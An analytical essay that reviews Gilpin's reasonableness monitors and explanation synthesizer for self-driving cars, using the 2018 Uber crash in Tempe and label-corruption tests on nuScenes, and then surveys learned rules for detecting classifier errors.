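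Another possible fault is a mismatch between the names in the 2019 rule and those in the data. The thesis includes a log for a street scene in which a car waits at a red light with a woman and a man in its path. The log lists them as "some_pedestrians", while the pattern in the 2019 rule uses "some_pedestrian". Unless the full rule file declares that name to be a variable, the pattern does not match, the "else" branch runs, and the explanation is "No obstructions" despite the two people in the car's path.

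A camera system that overlooks the two people would have the same effect, since it would add no triple about them to the log. The description "No obstructions" is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. "No pedestrian reported" would be accurate in every case and would prompt readers to consider whether the camera missed someone.

A real rule book is harder to review because its rules interact. Gilpin took the driving rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual, using a script that picked out sentences with words such as "if", "then" and "because". The script produced 221 rules, and Gilpin kept 90. A reviewer can read 90 rules in an afternoon, but they form 4,005 pairs, and any pair might conflict in some situation, as the pedestrian and speed rules do. Local exceptions add to the work. Massachusetts law allows a right turn on red, but Gilpin notes that most intersections around Boston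 ban it.

### Twenty-four driving situations

To test the vehicle rules, Gilpin combined four states of the traffic light (red, yellow, green or no light), three motions (moving forward, turning or stopping) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. She labelled each of the 24 resulting cases as reasonable or unreasonable. The monitor classified all 24 correctly, compared with 82% for the scene descriptions.

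The perfect score is unsurprising, as Gilpin acknowledges. There are so few possible situations that rules can cover them all, and a table with 24 entries would also have scored 100%. These cases also don't depend on ConceptNet, which caused most of the errors on the scene descriptions. As with the scene descriptions, Gilpin supplied both the cases and the labels, so the score is not evidence of how the rules would perform on a road. She expected accuracy to fall once a working vehicle required more complex rules.

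The cases leave out some facts that the right answer depends on. "Yellow light, moving forward, no pedestrian" gets the same label whether the car is 50 metres from the junction or already entering it. Adding distance, speed or the traffic behind would multiply the number of cases, and the rules would then need thresholds, such as the distance at which a car is too close to stop.

An exhaustive test of this kind is still useful. It would have caught the reversed pedestrian rule, for instance in the case of a green light with a pedestrian ahead. An engineer who reruns the 24 cases after every change to the rules will catch many mistakes that a tired reader would miss.

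### Why a triple cannot mention another triple

The log is taken as true in all 24 cases. A triple such as (some_pedestrians, InPathOf, my_car) doesn't show whether it came from the camera or another sensor, or that sensor's confidence, just as the triple about the zebra could not include its 84%. In the version of RDF that Gilpin used, a triple's subject and object can each be a named or unnamed thing, and the object can also be text or a number, but neither can be another triple.

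The traditional way around this is reification, which invents a name for the statement and uses four triples to record that it is a statement and what its subject, relation and object are. A fifth triple can then give the score. *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), a talk from the Knowledge Graph Conference (KGC), treats reification as something that needed fixing, and using five triples in place of one makes a log hard to read. AIR instead adds quotation to RDF's notation. In the pedestrian rule, curly brackets surround the triple about compliance, so the rule can contain that triple without asserting it.

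For the later part of the thesis, which compares the outputs of several subsystems, Gilpin stored the triples in a table made with pandas, a Python library for tabular data. Each row has an index that other triples can refer to. If row 17 contains (animal-1, IsA, zebra), another row can give its confidence as (17, HasConfidence, 0.84). This is simple and works well within one program, but row 17 would contain something else in another program's table, so the method lacks part of what made a web standard attractive.

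The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains RDF, is now changing the standard itself. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) allows a triple to be the object of another triple. In its example, Bob claims that Alice's family name is Liddell, and the data record his claim without asserting that he is right. For the zebra, one could write:

- (claim-1, reifies, (animal-1, IsA, zebra))
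- (claim-1, source, classifier)
- (claim-1, confidence, 0.84)

None of these triples asserts that the animal is a zebra. A monitor could therefore store a label, its score and an objection to the label without adding a possibly false statement to its facts. It could also store a second claim, that another sensor reported a horse, without making the data inconsistent.

RDF 1.2 is not finished. Lassila (2026) told the working group in April that the first two RDF 1.2 specifications had become Candidate Recommendations after more than three years of work. At this stage, W3C asks programmers to try out a specification before it becomes final. For the specification that defines the meaning of triples, W3C requires at least two independent implementations to pass every test. The minutes of W3C's *RDF and SPARQL Working Group* (2026) show that members were still reviewing proposed changes on 13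 August, and RDF 1.1, from 2014, was still the latest completed version.

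## Three sensors that disagree: the 2018 Tempe crash

A self-driving car senses the same object in several ways, and the results can conflict. Gilpin built a system named Anomaly Detection through Explanations to settle such conflicts. This system is the part of her thesis that needed the table of numbered triples. Her main example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

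The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg (Fortune, 2018), was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account of what the car perceived is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

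### What the car perceived

The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar unit, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted each object's path from the object's tracking history, which listed where the sensors had already found it, and its goal, which depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of travelling along that lane.

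Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. The investigators reconstructed this sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, like all later labels) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
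| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Radar first detected Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. She was walking across the road from left to right, but until the last moments the software predicted that she would stay still or move parallel to the car. A few successive positions would have shown her sideways movement, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

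The software never applied the label "pedestrian", and the label alone might not have been enough to predict the crossing. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from their measured speed, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

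After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That version also labelled her and predicted her path correctly, so we can't tell from the simulation how much keeping the tracking history would have helped on its own.

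### A second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard again or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely without decelerating faster than 7 metres per second squared or increasing that deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It could not avoid the collision within those limits, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

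Even without the one-second delay, the deceleration could not have reached its maximum in the 1.2 seconds available, because at the permitted rate it would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. The 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency therefore mattered much more than the second of suppressed braking.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever the computer was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

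The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to react. The agency listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause does not include the changing labels, which come under a separate finding that Uber did not adequately manage the risks from its software's known limitations.

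### One monitor for each subsystem

Gilpin modelled her system on committees, whose members can notice and correct one another's bad work. Her simplified car has three subsystems: vision, lidar and vehicle control. She calls the third "tactics", and it covers braking, steering and power. The simplified car has no radar, although radar was the first sensor to detect Herzberg in the actual crash.

The subsystems produce very different data. Vision produces labels, lidar produces thousands of points in space, and vehicle control produces messages about pedals and wheels. A program first turns each output into a short description in triples, such as "a large object is moving", and each subsystem has its own reasonableness monitor to judge the description. For the Tempe crash, the three monitors gave these results:

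| Subsystem | Description | Verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | one object is labelled a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object | unreasonable | discount |
| Lidar | a large object is moving | reasonable | avoid |
| Vehicle control | the car has been going fast and straight for ten seconds | reasonable | proceed |

A monitor that checked each label separately would have accepted "vehicle" and "bicycle", because both belong on a road. This monitor compares labels over time, and the only connection it found between the two was that such things can be in the same place. The change in labels would also have violated Aréchiga and colleagues' condition that labels stay constant between frames, as early as 5.2 seconds before impact.

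The monitor's reason is rather odd, though. "Unknown object" means the object has no label yet, so it doesn't contradict "bicycle", and in ordinary English a bicycle is a vehicle. A camera approaching something in the dark should be able to go from "unknown" to "bicycle" without being flagged. Switching back and forth between labels, as Uber's software did, is better evidence of a fault.

Gilpin adds that an unreasonable output should be given less weight in later decisions but not discarded. The vision system may misidentify the object and still correctly detect that something is there.

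### How the threat rule settles the conflict

Lidar's monitor recommends avoiding the object, while the monitor for vehicle control recommends proceeding. The explanation synthesizer, a program that combines the monitors' triples, resolves this by testing them against a ranked list of goals:

1. passenger safety
2. passengers' perceived safety
3. passenger comfort
4. efficiency, such as a short route

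Gilpin implemented only the first. Let s be the state of the scene at one moment and t its state at the next. Passengers are safe between s and t if the car keeps the same velocity and no object is a threat in either state. The velocity is a description such as "fast and forward", so small changes don't count. The definition of a threat is

x is a threat in s if and only if x is moving in s, x is near the car in s, and x is large in s.

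The synthesizer uses backward chaining. It starts from the goal, looks for the conditions that would establish it, and then looks for the conditions that would establish those. This produces an argument tree whose branches are joined by "and" or "or". A threat must be moving, near, and large, so an object that lacks any one of these properties is harmless.

The derivation for the crash goes as follows:

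1. The car is moving fast and forward in both states, so the condition on velocity holds.
2. The lidar data contain an object, input_data[4], with the triples (input_data[4], moving, True) and (input_data[4], IsA, large_object). It is also near the car, so all three ways of being harmless fail.
3. The synthesizer adds the triple (input_data[4], IsA, threat).
4. The condition that there are no threats now fails, so the synthesizer cannot establish that passengers are safe if the car proceeds. Lidar's recommendation therefore overrides the one from vehicle control.

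The final explanation recommends veering and slowing down, because the car is going too fast to stop suddenly. It describes vision as inconsistent and lidar as having a "reasonable and strong claim" that the car should avoid the object.

The advice in that verdict to discount vision comes from vision's own monitor, and the argument tree contains no labels. Lidar takes priority because it reported a threat, but nothing in the tree checks whether the report is correct. If lidar reported the same three properties for a cloud of steam, the derivation would be identical. Giving priority to whichever sensor reports danger makes sense if hitting a person is far worse than braking for nothing. But Uber suppressed the brakes because of false alarms, and the threat rule cannot recognise them.

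The rule also depends heavily on what "near" means, but it gives no distance. Gilpin prints only some of the lidar triples, and none of those concerns distance. At 44 mph a car covers about 20 metres each second. If "near" means within 20 metres, the warning comes one second before impact, which is no better than Uber's software managed. If it means within 100 metres, the warning comes five seconds before impact, but many ordinary objects will also count as near.

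The tree lets a person change a fact and run the argument again. For example, the synthesizer would find no threat without the triple that marks the object as large, so the verdict depended on the object's size. Gilpin suggests that such queries could be useful in court.

### What was written in by hand

The data in this example came from a simulation, not from Uber's car. Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and analysed the log afterwards. CARLA could not simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin added noise to the lidar data by hand to represent the bicycle's length. She also wrote in the changing vision labels by hand, taking them from the official description of the crash.

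The vision monitor therefore found an inconsistency that Gilpin had introduced. The change to the lidar data also matters because it affected the object's size, which the threat rule depends on. She gives no result for a pedestrian without a bicycle.

She produced the lidar description of a moving object by processing the simulated data herself. Uber's software had no velocity for the object 5.2 seconds before impact, and it predicted a stationary object after most of the later label changes. If a monitor had relied on that software's output, the condition "x is moving" would not have been met at those moments, and the monitor would have detected the threat only intermittently as the labels changed. To avoid this, a monitor would need its own record of where objects had been.

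The simulation shows that the rules can produce the intended verdict from a description of the crash, but it isn't evidence that they would have done so from the data on the night. To measure accuracy, Gilpin used real driving data with deliberately corrupted labels.

### The explanation and the final findings

Gilpin wanted the system's explanation to resemble the official one, and she modelled the example on *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. Investigators released that report in May 2018 and warned that its information might be corrected. As Fortune reported at the time, it described an object labelled first as unknown, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and it did not establish a probable cause. The final report, which appeared about nine months before the thesis, changed the account in several ways. In that version, the first label was "vehicle", and the labels then went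 back and forth.

The most important difference is which sensor produced the labels. The passage that Gilpin quotes attributes them to "the self-driving system software", and she assigned them to vision. NTSB's final timeline attributes every label after the first to lidar. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, when most of the relabelling was already over. The final report therefore supports nearly the opposite of the synthesizer's verdict, "discount vision and trust lidar", because the unstable labels came from lidar.

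Moving those labels to the lidar monitor would presumably make its verdict "unreasonable" too. The car would then have no reasonable report of an obstacle until very late, unless the synthesizer kept the detection while discounting the label. To do that, the synthesizer would need Gilpin's principle that a discounted output can still serve as evidence, which would be easy to apply if "something large is there" and "it is a bicycle" were separate triples.

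The explanation captures some of the factors in the crash and omits others:

| Factor in the final report | In the system's explanation? |
|---|---|
| The object's label kept changing | Yes, but attributed to vision |
| The software discarded the tracking history | No |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | No |
| The software suppressed braking and would not brake merely to soften an impact | No |
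| Volvo's emergency braking was off | No |
| The operator was watching her phone | No |
| Uber and Arizona supervised the testing poorly | No |

It also includes the principle, missing from the table, that an object can be worth avoiding even if the software cannot identify it. The final report supports the principle, which Uber's software lacked for most of the approach.

Some of the omissions would be easy to repair. A fourth monitor could watch the operator and produce the triple (operator, looksAt, phone), and a fifth could report that Volvo's automatic braking was off. The discarded history is harder to detect, because the triples describe each subsystem's output and the fault lay in how the software handled its own records. Finding it would take a model of how tracking should work, with rules such as that an object keeps its past positions when its label changes. De Kleer and Williams's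 method could then compare the model with the data, as it does with the multipliers.

The system could not take Uber's management into account. In the autumn of 2017 the company reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators. Someone could write these facts as triples, but the car's sensors could not supply them, and no rule about a single drive would connect them to a phone in the centre console. Citing a press report, Gilpin attributes the crash to failed communication between subsystems. That fits the conflict between the two braking systems fairly well, but it omits the operator's distraction by her phone, which the investigators listed as the first cause.

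The advice itself also conflicts with the findings. The NTSB found that the car could have stopped from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds, and that hard braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped it before it reached Herzberg. "Too fast to stop suddenly" was therefore untrue for more than half of the approach. The phrase reflects Gilpin's rule against sudden stops at high speed. Uber's software similarly avoided hard braking, and the investigators concluded that testing was more dangerous because the software would not brake when a crash was unavoidable.

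"Veer" is incomplete without a direction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer to the right of the object. Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later that route was no longer possible. The threat rule records that an object is moving but not its direction, so it cannot help decide which way to veer.

### A small child in the road

Suppose a three-year-old is walking across the road 15 metres ahead of the car. The child is moving and near, but probably not a "large object", although Gilpin gives no threshold. The definition uses "if and only if", so an object that is not large cannot be a threat. The child therefore counts as harmless in the third way, the goal of passenger safety is satisfied, and the synthesizer does not rule out proceeding.

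This would not change if vision correctly reported "child" in every frame and its monitor found the label reasonable, because the threat rule does not use labels. The rule could therefore work at Tempe, where the labels were useless, but it cannot distinguish a child from a plastic bag. Gilpin justifies the size condition on the grounds that small unidentified objects do not usually harm the vehicle, but that is true of a child as well as a plastic bag.

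The condition on movement causes similar trouble. An adult who stops in the road to pick up a dropped phone and a lorry broken down across the lane are both near and large, but the rule finds no threat because neither is moving. A lorry overtaking safely in the next lane is moving, near and large, so the rule treats it as a threat until it has gone. The rule needs to check whether the object and the car are on course to collide, which Uber's software predicted wrongly.

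Even with better conditions, the goals would still be a problem. Three of the four concern passengers and the fourth concerns efficiency, so a pedestrian matters in the argument only as a possible danger to the people in the car. According to *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, the car in Tempe carried only an operator and no passengers. If she counts as a passenger, no passenger was injured, and Herzberg's death violated none of the four goals.

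Gilpin calls passenger safety a straightforward priority for self-driving and says that weighing outside factors can lead to the trolley problem, the dilemma of whom to sacrifice when someone must die. But protecting pedestrians rarely requires solving that dilemma. The investigators describe nothing in Tempe that would have made hard braking seriously dangerous to the operator, so the car could have had both passenger safety and not hitting people as goals without conflict.

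With that goal in the list, the car could treat any unidentified object on course to collide with it as a possible person until the sensors established that the object was harmless. This rule would cover the child and, if the car predicted her path correctly, Herzberg. It would also make the car brake more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing emergency braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so its report is weak evidence about a car travelling at 44 mph.

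## Deliberately corrupted labels in the nuScenes driving data

The Tempe simulation covered a single crash, so it could not show how often Gilpin's system catches an error or raises a false alarm. To measure that, she needed thousands of perception outputs, some of them known to be wrong. Public driving data contained no wrong outputs because people had corrected the labels and boxes by hand, so she deliberately corrupted the labels in one such data set, nuScenes.

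Gilpin chose nuScenes, a collection of drives through dense traffic in Boston and Singapore, filmed by cameras with a 360-degree view around the car. *nuScenes* (2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with three-dimensional boxes around objects from 23 classes. She used the "mini" version, which has 18,538 boxes. A parked car gets a new box in every frame that shows it, so the number of distinct objects is much lower.

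### Swapped labels and enlarged boxes

For each frame, Gilpin's program randomly assigned every object a one or a zero and corrupted the objects assigned a one, about half of the total. It gave some of them a different label, chosen at random in a way that preserved the overall mix of labels. It left the labels of others unchanged but gave them a box of the wrong size.

Gilpin added a random amount between 0 and 2σ to the sizes, where σ is the standard deviation of the object's size, a measure of how much such sizes normally vary. Adding arbitrary numbers would have made the test too easy, since a car 20 metres wide is obviously wrong. If cars are 1.9 metres wide on average and σ is 0.2 metres, a car of average width is labelled as between 1.9 and 2.3 metres wide. Many of these widths are normal, and a label that is off by five centimetres is hardly an error.

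The added amount was never negative, so boxes could only grow, and the experiment did not include any that were made too small. A box that is too small is arguably a worse mistake than one that is too large, because the car might plan to drive through the part of a lorry that the box leaves out.

### A traffic cone as tall as a person

In one frame with 69 objects, the program changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone". The system then reported that at least one object was unreasonable, and explained that the cone "is not a reasonable size: it is too tall". With the original label, it had described the same object as about the right size, fairly close and to the right. The objection is sound, because the bounding box of one adult in the data is 1.64 metres tall, which would be unusually tall for a traffic cone.

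However, the justification "too tall" does not identify the error, because a mislabeled pedestrian and a cone with an enlarged box would both produce it. Gilpin expected the synthesizer to identify which subsystem had failed and why, but her published results include no separate score for this.

The explanation ends with "Ignoring objects detected to the right". The object on the right is a person, so a car that followed this advice would ignore that person because of a bad label. The advice also conflicts with Gilpin's principle of discounting an unreasonable output without discarding it.

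In a second example, the program relabelled a car as an adult pedestrian. The system correctly flagged this pedestrian as too wide and too deep. It also flagged the location as too far away to be close to a street, although it had rated the same location "somewhat close" under the original label. Changing the label does not change the object's location, so this second reason is suspect even though the verdict is right.

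### Results with and without the synthesizer

Gilpin compared three settings. Without the synthesizer, the system reports every error that any subsystem's monitor finds. In the second setting, it always prefers one arbitrarily chosen subsystem. In the third, the safety priority, it is readier to classify an object as erroneous if the object counts as a threat under the rule used for Tempe. The results are averages over ten runs, each with new random corruption:

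| Setting | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| One preferred subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Each row adds to 100%, so the figures appear to be shares of all objects. If so, a false positive is a sound object that the system flagged, and a false negative is a corrupted object that it did not flag. Half the objects were corrupted, so the error rates within each half are twice those shares. With the safety priority, the system missed 3.4% of the corrupted objects and flagged 9.6% of the sound ones. Without the synthesizer, it missed 14.6% and flagged 14.2%.

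The synthesizer's effect on errors depends on which priority it uses. With the safety priority, it reduced both false positives and false negatives, as reported in Gilpin's poster on the project. Preferring one subsystem reduced false negatives but raised false positives from 7.1% to 7.9%.

In the table, the first setting missed more than twice as many errors as a setting that relies mainly on one subsystem. It should have missed no more if it reports every error that any monitor finds. The evaluation may have counted a verdict as correct only if it identified the faulty subsystem, in which case 3.4% and 9.6% are not simply rates of missed errors and false alarms.

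The low miss rate is also surprising given how small the changes in size were. Suppose a simple rule rejects any box whose length, width or height is more than 2σ from the average for its class. If sizes follow a bell curve, the added amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 2σ, and the three dimensions vary independently, the rule catches only about half of the enlarged boxes and also rejects about 13% of the untouched ones. Even if the system caught every swapped label, it would miss more than 3.4% of all errors under this rule unless enlarged boxes made up less than 7% of them.

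So perhaps nearly all the errors were swapped labels, or perhaps σ measured the variation across all classes together, which would have made an enlarged pedestrian easy to spot. Gilpin does say that the small size changes made errors hard to separate from noise, and that false positives and false negatives fell almost to zero when the changes were much larger than 2σ.

### If one label in a hundred were wrong

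Half the objects in the experiment were wrong, which no working detector would come close to. As with the scene descriptions, rarer errors would mean a larger share of false alarms. The share of alarms that are true equals

p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f],

where p is the share of objects that are wrong, d is the share of wrong objects that the system catches, and f is the share of sound objects that it flags. For the safety priority, d is 96.6% and f is 9.6%. In the experiment p was 50%, so about 91% of the alarms were true.

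If only 1% of the labels were wrong, 1,000 of 100,000 objects would be mislabeled, and the system would catch 966 of them. It would also flag 9.6% of the 99,000 correctly labeled objects, raising 9,504 false alarms. Only about 9% of the 10,470 alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the system would have to flag only about 1% of correctly labeled objects.

The 1% is an illustration, and the rates hold only if the table gives shares of all objects and the program corrupted half of them. The calculation also assumes that the rates stay the same when errors are rare, which may be too pessimistic because every sound object in the experiment had corrupted neighbours. If the system casts doubt on objects near a bad one, as "Ignoring objects detected to the right" suggests, it would raise fewer false alarms in clean frames. Finally, the calculation assumes that real errors are as easy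 to catch as the inserted ones, which is probably too optimistic.

This many false alarms would be unmanageable in a moving car. A frame with 69 correctly labeled objects would produce between six and seven on average, and if they occurred independently, only about one such frame in a thousand would have none. The same rates would be much more useful to a team checking labels in an office. The team could find 966 of the 1,000 errors by reviewing the 10,470 flagged objects and skip almost 90% of the data.

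### Mistakes that a trained detector makes

A randomly swapped label doesn't depend on what the object looks like. Scale AI, the company that labelled nuScenes, counts 493,322 cars and 208,240 adult pedestrians in the data, about 42% and 18% of the boxes. If the replacement labels follow the proportions of the whole data set, about half of the relabelled adults become cars. Only about one in a hundred becomes a "construction worker" or "police officer", the labels that fit an adult's size. Most swaps therefore produce a mismatch between label and size, such as a car 60 centimetres wide, which a size check would almost always catch.

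In the experiment, a relabelled pedestrian kept a pedestrian's box, and the mismatch between label and box revealed the error. A trained detector is more likely to confuse things that resemble each other, such as a bus and a lorry or a child and a bollard, and these are often similar in size. The detector also computes the label and the box from the same sensor data, so a mistake can affect both. For example, only five lidar points fell on the adult whose box is 1.64 metres tall. The people who drew that box still got a sensible size, but a detector that took those five points for a cone might well draw a cone-sized box.

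Detectors also overlook objects and report objects that are not there. Gilpin's program introduced neither kind of error, since it only altered existing boxes. A monitor that checks a list of objects cannot check an object that is missing from the list. A detector built for the official nuScenes detection contest also cannot label wheelchairs or strollers correctly, because the contest leaves them out.

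Real mistakes can also last for several frames, since poor light or a parked van that makes a pedestrian hard to recognise in one frame is likely to do the same in the next. Gilpin corrupted each frame separately and left out these longer errors because creating them requires careful tracking of every object. A label that changes at random from frame to frame would break Aréchiga and colleagues' condition that labels stay constant, but a pedestrian mislabelled as a traffic cone for five seconds would satisfy it.

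Inserted errors can be more realistic if they are based on the errors that perception systems make. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2024) propose a procedure for building statistical models of perception errors from data, so that a driving simulator can reproduce the errors without simulating the sensors. They evaluated it with nuScenes and Apollo, an open-source driving program. Errors from such a model would test Gilpin's system harder than random swaps, but the model would still have to capture how label and size errors occur together.

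### The missing test on real errors

Gilpin knew that real errors would be a better test and had considered using the mistakes of the leading entries in the nuScenes contests. But the organisers keep the test data private, and most of the best programs were not open source. She found many pretrained detectors, but none for the nuScenes contests, and adapting the available code would have required major changes.

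Those obstacles are now much smaller because several research groups have published detectors with weights trained on nuScenes. A researcher could run one of these on scenes with public labels, match its boxes to the human ones, and give all of its output to the monitor. The results would have to count wrong labels, wrong sizes and invented objects separately, since the monitor may be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another. They should also count overlooked objects, even if the monitor can do nothing about them.

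*Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a follow-up by Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, does not appear to have filled the gap. Its abstract reports the system's accuracy on driving scenarios and data, and leaves "other error evaluations" for future work. Gilpin's *Accountability Layers* (2023) again presents a complex machine as a hierarchy of subsystems that monitor themselves, and its abstract mentions no test on a detector's own errors.

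Gilpin has since worked on DANGER, a framework that generates dangerous scenes for testing machine learning. In *Frame-Based Scenes Understanding*, Liu and Gilpin (2025) return to structured descriptions for perception in self-driving cars. There is still no clear evidence that anyone has measured how well the synthesizer handles a trained detector's mistakes.

Other researchers start from a model's own mistakes. *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification* (Bonnier, 2025) looks for patterns in a classifier's mistakes on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training). It uses these patterns to estimate the probability that the classifier, which takes several kinds of input, will fail on a new, unlabelled case. Nobody has to guess in advance what a typical error looks like, but the patterns come from one model and may not fit another.

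## Learned rules that flag a model's errors

Like Bonnier, the computer scientist Paulo Shakarian and his colleagues start from a model's own mistakes, but they turn patterns in those mistakes into short logical rules, which they call error detection and correction rules. A detection rule flags a prediction of class c as probably wrong if at least one condition on a list holds. An engineer supplies candidate conditions, and a program uses labelled examples to choose the ones that tend to accompany errors. Nobody has to write the finished rule, whereas Gilpin wrote hers about mailboxes by hand.

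*Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) uses such rules to check neural networks that classify GPS tracks as travel on foot or by bicycle, bus, car or train. One condition compares a track's speed with a threshold based on the highest speeds in the training data, so it might flag a track labelled as walking at 60 km/h. Other conditions use extra classifiers, each of which detects a single mode of travel, such as train. For the three networks examined, the rules caught between 78% and 98% of the errors, and at least 98.7% of the flags were correct.

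### When deleting a label helps

Suppose a detector labels 100 objects "traffic cone" and 80 of them are cones. Its precision for cones, P, is the share of these labels that are correct, or 0.8. A rule flags every "cone" whose box is taller than 1.2 metres. It flags ten objects, and six of them are not cones. The share of labels it flags is s = 0.1, and the share of flagged labels that are wrong is q = 0.6.

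If the system deletes the ten labels, 90 remain. Four of the deleted labels were correct, so 76 of the 90 are correct and precision rises to 84.4%. In general the new precision is

P′ = [P − s(1 − q)] / (1 − s),

and subtracting P gives the change:

P′ − P = s × [q − (1 − P)] / (1 − s).

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so precision improves exactly when q > 1 − P, meaning that the flagged labels are wrong more often than the detector's "cone" labels are overall. Here the threshold is 20%, and q is well above it.

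The rule lowers recall, R, the share of real cones that the detector labels as cones. It deletes four of the 80 correct labels, so recall falls by 5% of its value, for example from 0.80 to 0.76. In general, recall falls by s(1 − q) × R / P. This loss can be zero but never negative, because deleting labels cannot recover a cone that the detector missed.

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, prove both formulas using conditional probability, without assuming that the condition and the errors are independent. They call a condition "error detecting" if precision among the predictions that meet it is no higher than overall precision, and they prove that this is equivalent to P′ being at least as high as P. This definition is broad enough to include a coin toss, which leaves precision unchanged.

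Even the strict version is easy to meet when the classifier is good. In the earlier calculation for Gilpin's monitor, 1% of the labels were wrong and only about 9% of the alarms were true. That 9% is still well above 1%, so deleting every flagged label would raise precision from 99% to 99.96%, but it would also delete almost a tenth of the correct labels.

Whether a lower share of correct flags is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged items. In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025), a second model answers flagged maths problems again. Using three kinds of rule instead of one lowered the share of correct flags from 76.1% to 48.8% but raised final accuracy from 86.0% to 87.7%.

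### Choosing the conditions

Suppose the engineer has two more candidate conditions for the traffic cones. One is that a second detector labels the object "pedestrian", which is true of 10 other objects, including four errors. The other is that the camera took the picture at dusk, which is true of another 20 objects, also including four errors.

| Conditions in the rule | Labels flagged | Errors among them | Precision afterwards | Correct labels kept | F1 for errors |
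|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tall box | 10 | 6 | 84.4% | 95% | 0.40 |
| tall box or second detector | 20 | 10 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0.50 |
| tall box, second detector or dusk | 40 | 14 | 90% | 67.5% | 0.47 |

A condition's usefulness depends on which others are already in the rule. The dusk condition is useless on its own, because a fifth of the "cones" at dusk are wrong, the same share as among all "cones". Once the other two conditions have removed ten errors, only an eighth of the remaining labels are wrong, so adding the dusk condition raises precision.

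Xi and colleagues let the engineer set a limit, ε, on the loss of recall. Their program repeatedly adds the condition that catches the most errors, as long as the total loss stays within the limit. With 100 real cones and a detector recall of 0.8, a limit of 0.05 allows the rule to lose five cones. The tall-box condition loses four and the second-detector condition would lose six more, so the program stops after the first. With a limit of 0.1, it would add both. In the GPS experiments, recall never fell by more than the limit.

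Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, point out that this procedure optimises the classifier's precision and not the detection of errors. They instead maximise the F1 score for errors, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of errors that the rule flags:

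F1 = 2 × (errors flagged) / (labels flagged + all errors).

Their program adds conditions to the rule one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the fewest new flags per new error caught. Afterwards, it keeps the version of the rule with the highest F1, which in the table is the one with two conditions.

### Two labels that contradict each other

Kricheli and colleagues applied the rules to photographs. Their classifiers give each image a coarse label, such as "tank", and a fine one, such as "T-14". One rule rejects "tank" if the fine label is not among six types of tank, and another rejects "T-14" if the coarse label is not "tank". Anyone who knows the subject can review such rules, and might object, for example, that the corresponding list for self-propelled artillery includes the D-30, a towed howitzer.

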